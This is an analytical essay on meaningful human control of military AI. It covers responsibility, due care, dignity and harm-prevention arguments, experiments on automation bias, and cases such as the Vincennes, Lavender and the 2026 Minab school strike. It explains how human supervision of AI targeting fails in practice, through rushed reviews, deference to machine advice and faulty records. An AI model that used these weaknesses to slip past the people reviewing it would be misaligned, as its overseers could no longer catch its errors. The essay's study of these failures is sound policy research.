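Taddeo and colleagues propose two complementary ways of deciding which humans are responsible for an AI system's results. One, the linear approach, follows the chain of command, control and communication, and makes decision-makers responsible for unwanted results, whether caused by a malfunction, unpredictable behaviour or a bad decision. Holding them responsible is fair only if they knew how the system worked in that setting, how likely it was to surprise them and how much control it needed, so the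 approach depends on training.

The radial approach deals with harm that nobody intended and that no single act explains. Suppose a logistics system sends a field hospital's blood supplies to the wrong base because a supplier had changed the format of its data, a developer had reasonably assumed the old format, and a clerk had followed the manual. None of them did anything wrong, but under the radial approach all of them are fully responsible because they belong to the network that produced the result. Taddeo and colleagues compare this to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The purpose is to make everyone in the network more careful, not to punish them, and the approach works best when their reputations are at stake.

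They also wanted to avoid a fault they saw in the US Defense Innovation Board's scheme, which assigned responsibility at three levels: development, the conduct of hostilities, and redress afterwards. Since most unintended behaviour is traceable to a design choice, they feared that developers would bear nearly all the responsibility and commanders would take theirs less seriously.

Taddeo and colleagues write that the need for human control "follows from" human responsibility. This holds only for the linear approach, under which it is unfair to make officers answer for a system they could not restrain. The radial approach applies strict liability whether or not a person could have controlled the outcome, so everyone in a network could be fully responsible for a system that none of them can stop. Responsibility under the radial approach still gives good reasons for control, without making control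 strictly necessary. People who are liable have a motive to demand control, and an institution that makes them answer for results arguably owes them the means to affect those results.

### Doubts about the responsibility gap

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, denies that a lack of control leaves a gap. Himmelreich considers a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, after which the drone mistakenly bombs surrendering soldiers. Three claims about this case cannot all be true:

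- The commander had no control over this particular bombing.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for this particular bombing.

Himmelreich gives up the last claim but still holds the commander responsible for putting people in the region at risk. On Himmelreich's definition, commanders control an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen when they give a certain order and would not happen when they do not. The commander did not control the bombing of these soldiers, because in a similar situation the drone might have attacked something else or nothing. But the commander did control whether the drone put anyone in the region at risk. Similarly, a killer who runs a machine that picks one of two captives at random does not control which of them dies, but nobody would accept this as an excuse.

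People who take a risk with good intentions still have a duty to answer for it. Himmelreich describes a mountain-rescue commander whose rangers attempt a dangerous rescue in which the climber and a ranger die. The commander may be blameless but still has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise. Applied to military AI, this argument covers only commanders who had a real choice about deploying the system, and it leaves open whether they knew enough about the system to be responsible.

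Himmelreich's argument is convincing, but it is awkward for supporters of human control. If controlling the risk is enough for responsibility, a commander who knowingly releases a weapon that nobody can stop is fully responsible for taking that risk. Concern about responsibility is then a reason to understand a system before launching it, but a much weaker reason to fit an abort command.

Sparrow compared robots to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) reply that there is no responsibility gap in the case of child soldiers. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings they carried out, and so are his adult lieutenants. Giving weapons to those who lack the competence to use them is at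 least negligent, and this holds for robots too.

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may leave nobody to blame. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability it ought to have given its cost, its value and who bears the risk. If the heaviest rain in three hundred years brings it down, the deaths are tragic, but the engineers may have done nothing wrong. Makers can also be responsible without being blameworthy. A drug company that sells a malaria pill knowing that it causes occasional hallucinations is responsible for them, but may not deserve blame if they are rare enough. Simpson and Müller think that public authorities should regulate killer robots in a similar way, and that the decisive question is whether the robots spread risk fairly.

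The comparison with bridges is weaker in one respect, because most people who risk crossing a bridge also benefit from it, whereas villagers beneath an armed drone may get nothing from it and have no say. Simpson and Müller recognise that imposing risk without consent needs a justification, which is why fairness matters so much to them. A tolerance level also assumes that engineers can describe the conditions a system must work in, but an enemy, unlike a flood, will look for its weak points. Simpson and Müller have a good answer to the claim that every death needs someone to blame, but an armed force would still have to show that its own system was reliable enough.

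### The moral gambit

In 2022 Taddeo and Blanchard returned to the problem and concluded that neither approach from 2021 was good enough for autonomous weapons. Senior officers often lack the detailed knowledge they would need to be blamed fairly, and spreading responsibility over a network does not justify blaming any one member of it. Taddeo and Blanchard wanted "meaningful" moral responsibility, which is justified, fair, and accepted by people as a judgement on their own character. This is hard to achieve when a weapon behaves unpredictably, because nobody intended or could have foreseen what it did.

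Their solution is the moral gambit that Taddeo's book later took up, in which people accept responsibility even for what they did not intend. *A Moral Bind?* (2023), a published reply, notes that they must do so in advance. They must also volunteer, so nobody can order them to do it or write it into a job description. Armed forces should help them make an informed choice by buying systems whose workings people can interpret, assessing how predictable these systems are, and keeping records of how they were developed.

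Where civilians are at risk, the principle of distinction easily justifies Taddeo and Blanchard's refusal to allow the gambit for lethal weapons. The refusal is harder to justify where only soldiers are at risk, since many theorists think that soldiers give up their right not to be killed. Taddeo and Blanchard answer that soldiers give it up on the understanding that their enemies will kill them deliberately, not through a lost bet.

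Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons as lethal or non-lethal by purpose, so a weapon meant to destroy equipment counts as non-lethal even if it kills someone. The radar munition would count as non-lethal despite killing the families beside the truck. But they also require users to reduce the risk of unintended deaths to the lowest possible level, and a two-hour flight near an unguarded village would probably fail that condition.

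The gambit settles who will answer for a disaster but does nothing to prevent one. An officer can sincerely accept the blame and still be unable to call the munition back. It is also unclear how voluntary that acceptance could be in an organisation where officers follow orders and seek promotion. The gambit makes sense as an addition to human control but would be a poor substitute for it.

### Due care and double effect

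Due care concerns what attackers must do to avoid a death, which is a separate question from who is responsible for it. Just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind much of the law of war, requires more of attackers than good intentions.

1. Attackers must take reasonable care to spare civilians, even from harm they do not intend.
2. This duty lasts for as long as the attack can still do harm.
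3. When attackers use an AI system, new dangers to civilians may appear after the decision to use it.
4. Attackers can respond to these dangers only if someone is able to notice them and intervene.
5. Attackers must therefore keep this ability wherever they reasonably can.

The main objection comes from the same tradition. Under the doctrine of double effect, a general may bomb an arms factory knowing that some people nearby will die, provided that their deaths are neither the aim nor the means, and are not excessive relative to the military gain. If attackers may cause harm that they foresee with near certainty, it seems odd to forbid a system that only might harm someone by mistake. This objection is serious for the 2021 principle because collateral damage that commanders foresee but do not aim at is also an unintended consequence.

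Taddeo and colleagues reply in a footnote that proportionality, necessity and due care restrict the doctrine of double effect so tightly that it permits very few unwanted consequences. This reply is somewhat hasty, because armies rely on the doctrine routinely. A better reply is that the general has weighed the neighbours' lives against destroying the factory, but nobody has weighed the lives of the families who reached the village eighty minutes after launch.

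A commander could weigh the general chance of such accidents before launch, much as Himmelreich suggests. But double effect does not excuse carelessness. The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must actively try to reduce the harm they foresee, even at some risk to themselves. A commander who could easily have added a video link and chose not to has not done this. The commander has a much better defence if the only available link would have revealed a crew's position to enemy gunners.

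### The dignity of those targeted

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that machines should not decide to kill people however well they do it. Asaro co-founded the association of scholars that demanded full situational awareness in 2014. Asaro's view, along with those of later writers on dignity, supports an argument of this form:

1. Every person has a worth that others must respect, including an enemy they may lawfully kill.
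2. To respect it, whoever takes a life must consider that life and judge that there is sufficient reason to end it.
3. A machine can classify a person as a target but cannot appreciate what a life is worth.
4. Leaving the decision to a machine therefore wrongs the target, even if the attack is lawful and the machine makes no error.
5. A human being must therefore make an informed and considered decision each time.

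Asaro draws on the right to due process. An accused person can ask a judge whether a rule fits their case, and Asaro thinks this requires a human who can interpret the rule. Amanda Sharkey (2018) collects several later versions of the argument in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. The lawyer Christof Heyns objects that an autonomous weapon reduces people to objects for destruction and leaves them no chance to appeal to an enemy's humanity. Heyns adds that it compromises the dignity of those in whose name it kills, because they lose the opportunity to make a moral decision.

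Critics can point out that older weapons, such as artillery shells, do not appreciate the worth of a life either, and that gunners firing at map coordinates may never think about the individuals they hit. Defenders of the argument can answer that an officer decided the people at those coordinates were worth attacking. But that decision may have been very crude, and it is hard to see why a crude human decision shows more respect than a careful automated one.

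Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too. Because the concept of dignity is also ambiguous, she advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on it alone. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* gives dignity priority over strategic and military concerns. Sparrow moved in this direction in *Robots and respect* (2016), where he concedes that the usual criticisms do not rule out autonomous weapons in constrained roles against particular kinds of target, and then looks for a deeper objection in the foundations of just war theory.

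### Preventing harm

The simplest argument for control is that it saves lives and property.

1. AI systems sometimes cause harm that their users did not intend.
2. People who can notice a failure and intervene will prevent some of this harm.
3. Users must take precautions that prevent more harm than they cause.
4. Users must therefore keep human control wherever it does more good than harm.

Taddeo and colleagues support the first premise by noting that slight changes to a model's inputs can degrade its performance disproportionately. The second premise depends on how well operators perform under real conditions, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin disputes the assumption that humans make war safer. Soldiers have a dismal record of obeying the laws of war. They take revenge after heavy losses, lose experienced leaders and learn to see the enemy as less than human. A robot would not seek revenge,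 and it could let itself be destroyed rather than fire at a doubtful target. Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack forbidden by the law of war or the rules of engagement. If robots like this killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, insisting on human control would lead to more civilian deaths.

Asaro doubts that anyone can turn the law of war into code. Under Red Cross guidance, for example, a civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. Whether an act counts depends on how much harm it is likely to cause, how directly it causes that harm, and whether it is designed to help one side against the other. Applying these tests requires interpreting motives and social situations. Sharkey reports a related distinction between easy and hard problems of proportionality. Software might well choose the bomb that would kill the fewest children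 near a school, but deciding whether the target justifies any attack there is much harder. These doubts were stronger in 2012, before language models could argue both sides of a legal question. It is still hard for a machine to judge reliably in battle, with poor sensors and an enemy trying to deceive it.

Asaro's other reply is that even if software is better at recognising civilians, armies can use it to advise soldiers. Arkin's governor could even have a veto, so that an attack would need both the soldier's decision and the software's clearance. That would keep most of the benefit Arkin wants without removing the human. Remote operation already takes soldiers out of danger, which reduces the fear that leads to some mistakes. The case for removing people altogether then rests mainly on speed and unreliable communications, not on better behaviour.

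Requiring human review still conflicts with preventing harm when review makes results worse, for example because tired operators override correct warnings. Asaro would require review even of a system that measurably outperforms people. Preventing harm cannot justify that position, since it accepts additional deaths for the sake of human judgement. Its supporters need to explain how many deaths would be too many, and the civilians at risk might reasonably prefer the safer machine.

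### Which arguments let control vary with risk

The four arguments disagree about whether people may relax control when a system becomes safer, and about which systems need it at all.

| Reason for control | When the risk of error falls | AI that uses no force |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Control may decrease if someone informed still answers for the risk | Included, but a gap matters less when the harm is minor |
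| Due care | Control may decrease as the danger to civilians falls | Included if civilians could suffer, as in an attack on a power grid |
| Dignity | Every decision to kill still needs a human | Included only if the system decides about people's basic rights |
| Preventing harm | Control may decrease, even to nothing | Included wherever the system could do damage |

If an autonomous drone kills 1,000 people and correctly identifies 999 of them as enemy soldiers, someone who accepts the dignity argument will object to all 1,000 killings because no human made a considered decision about any of these people, whereas someone who cares only about preventing harm will worry about the one mistake. Giving a supervisor an off switch would not remove the dignity objection. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* observes that some duty-based arguments against autonomous weapons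 support particularly restrictive readings of meaningful human control.

The 2021 principle lets control vary with risk, so it fits badly with the dignity argument. This causes little trouble within the principle's stated scope of support and non-kinetic uses, where systems do not normally decide whom to kill. It is a problem when people apply the principle to weapons, because having one informed supervisor may meet the principle's minimum but fall far short of what Asaro requires.

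The principle also needs a justification beyond preventing harm. If harm were all that mattered, an institution could leave a system unattended whenever supervision caused more harm than it prevented, and there would be no fixed minimum level of human control. Responsibility explains why someone must at least understand the system. Due care explains why that person should be able to stop it, although only where this is reasonably possible. Neither argument clearly supports a minimum that applies in all circumstances, which is what Taddeo and colleagues want.

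Most of this reasoning does not depend on the use of force. Besides the lift, Matthias discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available and may wrongly tell healthy patients they have it. Asaro thinks similar arguments might apply to automated decisions about arrest, deportation, eviction and healthcare. A military system that selected people for detention could therefore raise the dignity objection even if it never fired a weapon.

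The case for human control is weakest for routine support work. Sparrow demands that someone be responsible for deaths in war, and Matthias notes that societies already share the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes. But even software that orders spare parts can waste money or leave a ship without a pump, so somebody should be able to correct it. A weekly check may be enough if staff can still cancel a wrong order, but weekly checks on a system that launches cyber-attacks would always come too late.

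## Whether people can exercise the control asked of them

The 2021 principle and the argument from preventing harm both depend on supervisors who can catch mistakes in time. Checking parts orders once a week does no good if the clerk cannot recognise a wrong one, and the same is true of an officer who approves targets. The evidence so far on whether people can catch mistakes at the speed and scale of a modern war is thin but fairly discouraging.

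### How supervision fails

Suppose software recommends a building as a target and an analyst must approve the attack. To stop a mistaken attack, the analyst has to examine the evidence, compare it with information the software did not supply, notice that the two conflict, and feel confident enough to reject the recommendation before the strike.

The analyst may have too little time to check each target. In a missile attack the enemy sets the pace, but when the analyst is reviewing a list of buildings to strike, the pressure usually comes from their own commanders, who want more strikes per day. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that human approval was enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene.

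More time does not help an analyst who has too little information. If the software took a building's label from an old database, an analyst who can see only that database will confirm the label after an hour of study, even if it is out of date.

Research from the 1990s onwards also suggests that people who monitor an automated system lose awareness of the situation and find it harder to step in (cited in Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, *Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that organisations use AI only where it is already very good, so its remaining errors are hard to detect. If a tool is wrong once in a thousand recommendations, an analyst who reviews fifty a day will encounter an error about once every four working weeks.

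Even an alert analyst may accept a machine's output without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Improving a system can weaken the human check on it. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the same paper, found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

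People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A supervisor who always overrules the machine has no more control over the outcome than one who never does.

### Experiments with machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to advice when identifying military aircraft. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person played ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft from an incomplete view. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right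 and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. With other factors held constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20 per cent of the time after advice from the AI. This rose to 25 per cent for people with some knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

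Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because switching is sensible when the advice is right. The participants also did barely better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct rounds out of five when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an adviser, so the study is weak evidence about crews who know their equipment.

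To study people closer to such crews, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimate rates of about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets also switched their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public.

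This is encouraging, but the cadets, though less gullible than the public, were no better at recognising good advice. They rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in roughly 44 per cent of the trials analysed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that military training caused the difference. West Point selects its cadets, and the public answered in 2022, before chatbots became common. The survey also took a median of twelve minutes, so it could not measure how attention changes over a long shift, and its design could not detect errors of omission.

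Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Their participants saw a series of eight aerial images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants identified the missing symbol from memory, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot warned that it was fallible, and its opinions were random.

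In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed in 67.3 per cent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Making the robot less humanlike made only a small difference. Participants who were initially unsure were more likely to reverse their identification.

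The participants in these experiments were not trained operators, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures. They never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. However, analysts who approve distant strikes may not get reliable feedback either.

The rates in the two aircraft studies and the robot study are not strictly comparable, but it probably matters a great deal whether people could check the answer for themselves. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only where they could, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on. If this explains the gap in rates, an institution that wants real supervision should care more about whether its analysts have independent evidence than whether they are sceptical by temperament.

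Working with a machine for months does not seem to stop people from deferring to its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command centre. They then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human, so the cadets deferred to the robot about as often as to the human. Nearly all of the 30 who changed did so again when the assistant recommended protecting civilians instead. No group answered again without advice, so some of the changes may have come simply from being asked twice.

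People can also learn a machine's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which participants worked with a biased AI and then without it. In one, participants made no fewer errors after the AI was removed. An analyst who learned to recognise targets by watching the software do it is therefore a poor independent check on that software.

Professional targeting crews might do better than any of these participants because they know their equipment and can consult colleagues, or worse because they work tired, under orders and sometimes under fire. None of these experiments followed such a crew through weeks of real recommendations with a known error rate, which would provide the most useful evidence for this debate.

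### The Vincennes and the Patriot

In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft and missiles. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, although crew members had reported that it was descending.

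The crew of the USS Vincennes had human control by most definitions when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655. People made the decision, had a live picture and were free to hold fire. They killed 290 people because they did not believe what their equipment showed. Anyone who thinks that human judgement makes weapons safer has to explain why it failed here. It probably failed because the crew had only minutes to decide and believed they were under attack, which are problems that a switch or veto cannot fix.

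During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn trace the incidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. In their account, an error in an automated aid set off a series of human and machine failures, which an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made easier.

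That practice makes automation bias harder to diagnose. If an organisation teaches crews to trust the automatic settings, a soldier who does so is following instructions. Kahn and colleagues likewise note that an organisation can, through its procedures, tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual operators to be sceptical would do little to fix this, because the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure.

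### Lavender

The most disputed case is Lavender, software that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that officers often spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. His sources also said that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

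The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to check independently that each target meets the legal criteria.

Later writers disagree about the report. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats the twenty-second approvals as a documented case in which a human was present but did not oversee anything. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

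It is reasonably clear that Israel used Lavender to help produce recommendations and that a person formally approved attacks. The review times and the error rate remain allegations by unnamed insiders. If the allegations are true, the check was nearly worthless, because confirming that a target is a man can catch an error only when the software has picked out a woman. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders exercised a kind of control over the rate of mistakes by choosing the threshold, but not over any particular mistake.

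### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The American and Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 used AI-assisted targeting on a much larger scale. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with the help of the Maven Smart System, which runs on software from Palantir. Klare (2026) cites senior US officials in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

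A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people may have spent longer than that on each, since many analysts can work at once and planners had been preparing targets in Iran for years. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small" and that this made meaningful human control increasingly difficult. Feldstein did not say how long reviews took, and the US military has not published a figure.

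Maven also reduces the number of people who handle each target. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which a US Army corps used it to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about twenty people instead of more than two thousand. This is much more efficient, but it also removes many of the people who might have noticed something wrong.

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts range from about 150 to 175. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although it has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the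 school site had been hit. By late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

The explanation for the strike rests on press reports. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that US military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was operating as a school. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) mentions only AI in its title, but reports that officials involved in the unreleased review named four causes: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI.

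How much AI contributed is still unresolved. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) mentions both a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site and retired general David Petraeus's belief that a human made the final decision. Pentagon officials likewise insist that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide. These claims are compatible, because a human can make the final decision on a recommendation without any way of knowing that it is wrong.

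If the reports about the database are right, the failure at Minab came mainly from faulty records. An analyst who compared the recommendation with the military's own records would have found that they agreed. Staff working without AI could have made the same mistake from the same records, and American forces have made similar mistakes before. AI may still have made the mistake more likely by giving people more targets to check. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on the *Washington Post*, describes hundreds of locations added to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack, each with a large amount of intelligence, some of it years old.

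*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the system was introduced, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not show that Maven caused the increase, but the civilian lives that supporters say better analysis will save have yet to appear in the evidence from Somalia.

### What careful review would cost

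The time careful review takes helps explain why institutions are tempted to hurry. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Analysts who spend 20 seconds on each target need less than six hours in total and catch 20 per cent of the errors. Analysts who spend 30 minutes on each need 500 hours and catch 80 per cent. The catch rates and the half hour are invented, because no one has published such figures for a real targeting staff.

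| | Hasty review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets caught | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong targets approved | 80 | 20 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| Total reviewing time | 5.6 hours | 500 hours |

One analyst could complete the hasty review in a single shift, but the careful one would take 63 analysts an eight-hour day. The extra 494 hours of work prevent 60 mistaken attacks, a little over eight hours for each. Few people would object to spending a day of an analyst's time to avoid bombing the wrong building, but an army that wants to strike all 1,000 targets tomorrow may not have 63 qualified analysts.

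A more accurate machine may not solve the problem. Suppose a new version halves the error rate to 5 per cent but produces 5,000 recommendations in the same period. It would recommend 250 wrong targets, and reviewers with the same 500 hours would have only six minutes for each recommendation. Even if they caught half the errors, 125 wrong targets would get through, more than the old version would have produced without any review.

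The table also overstates the analysts' accuracy by assuming that they never reject a correct target. If they wrongly rejected a tenth of the 900 correct recommendations, their commander would lose 90 targets and might well press them to approve more. A catch rate is also an average over different kinds of error, so careful analysts may catch nearly every error caused by a blurred photograph and still miss every building that the database mislabels.

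### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training has the most direct military evidence behind it, but that evidence comes mainly from the West Point comparison. In the nine-country survey, people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with none, so a short introductory course could make analysts defer to AI more. The survey compared different people rather than following anyone through a course, so it only suggests this risk, but that is a reason to prefer thorough training to a brief course.

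*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including cases that the trainers know to be wrong, but reports no trial of this idea. An institution could also measure how many errors its analysts catch by adding known errors to their workload and reliably removing them before any attack. It could then use its own figures in the table instead of guesses.

Changing the interface may also help. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing that advice only on request. Similar measures reduced excessive trust in an experiment, but the task was planning healthy meals, which is very different from deciding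 whether to kill.

Holbrook's own results give a further reason for caution about that proposal. Participants had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still gave way when it disagreed. An initial judgement seems to help little without evidence to support it. A more promising version would give an analyst recent images of a site without the software's label and ask what the building is. At Minab, this could have helped if the images were recent enough to show a school.

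After the Minab strike, the US military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World, the software can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its reviews of planned targets. These changes address the right problem, but the military has published no results from them, and Maven still cannot correct the official databases. The changes could also lead to errors of omission if analysts treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound.

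The evidence for capping the rate of recommendations is mostly arithmetic, and none of the experiments tested a cap. Twenty analysts who work eight hours a day and need half an hour per target can review 320 targets a day, so a commander who wants careful review would accept no more recommendations than that. A cap is useless against incoming missiles, because the enemy controls their timing. It is much more practical for buildings, which do not move, although commanders will object that an enemy can use the delay to empty them. Extra time will also not help analysts who have no new information to examine.

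Analysts must also feel free to reject the machine's recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that where managers measure people by how much they process, overriding the machine should not harm their careers. Taddeo makes a similar demand, which is harder to meet than a request for a new display because an officer whose superior has promised 1,000 strikes by morning will know they are expected to approve them.

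Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the AI's answer afterwards. O'Connor quotes him as saying that without this check, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Lewis also says that armed forces rarely get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask developers for them. Procurement rules could require both the features and the checks. But *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the Pentagon's rules for buying software contain no fixed mechanism to verify that meaningful human oversight is technically possible before a targeting program leaves the planning phase.

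## How the level of control is set by the risk

Someone must decide how much human oversight a program needs before anyone can verify that it allows enough. The 2021 principle leaves that decision to a rigorous risk assessment, but Taddeo and colleagues do not explain how to turn a list of risks into specific controls, such as a video link, a number of supervisors or a rule about who approves an attack. Other writers supply most of the missing steps, though they disagree about where to start and who may allow exceptions.

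### What goes into the assessment

*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, uses a method from climate policy that divides risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. The hazard is whatever could cause harm, including a weapon's payload, its range and its tendency to malfunction. Exposure means the people and things within the hazard's reach, and vulnerability means whatever makes them likely to suffer harm. Response means the measures that reduce the harm, such as a remote off switch.

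For the narrower question of how much control a system needs, seven factors cover most of what matters.

| Factor | Control should be tighter when |
|---|---|
| Severity | people could die or essential services could fail |
| Reversibility | nobody can undo the effect |
| Predictability | users cannot tell in advance what the system will act on |
| Environment | civilians are nearby or conditions change quickly |
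| Adversary | an enemy can deceive, jam or hack the system |
| Duration | the system keeps running long after anyone last checked the facts |
| Scale | many systems or many actions could go wrong together |

Severity and reversibility are easy to confuse. A false alarm that grounds an air force is severe, but commanders can lift the grounding within hours. Nobody can reverse a strike on a bus, so reviewing the decision afterwards cannot protect the passengers. Scale is also easy to underestimate. A hundred drones running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas a hundred soldiers would probably make different ones.

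Risk factors can make each other worse. A two-hour flight over empty sea is fairly safe, and so is a thirty-second flight near a town towards a target that someone is watching. But a two-hour flight near a town gives civilians many chances to come into danger.

Sources disagree about how much weight predictability deserves on its own. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban would still need a way to set a threshold. They add that a very unpredictable system might be acceptable if it could do only negligible harm.

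An institution could then work through the assessment in six steps:

1. Describe what the system will do, where, for how long and against whom.
2. Estimate the harm its errors could cause, and record how good the evidence for each estimate is.
3. Restrict the system wherever a restriction would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.
4. Set the level of control that the remaining risk requires, never going below the floor.
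5. Check that real people can provide this level with the time and information they will have.
6. Have someone senior enough accept the remaining risk, and list the changes that would reopen the assessment.

If the fifth step fails, the institution has to restrict the system further or abandon that use. This step is also the easiest to skip, because planners can promise careful review without working out how many analysts it would take.

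### Five levels of human control

The output of the assessment needs a scale. Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted one from research on how people supervise machines. (He chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and is not the Amanda Sharkey who wrote on dignity.)

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
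2. A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

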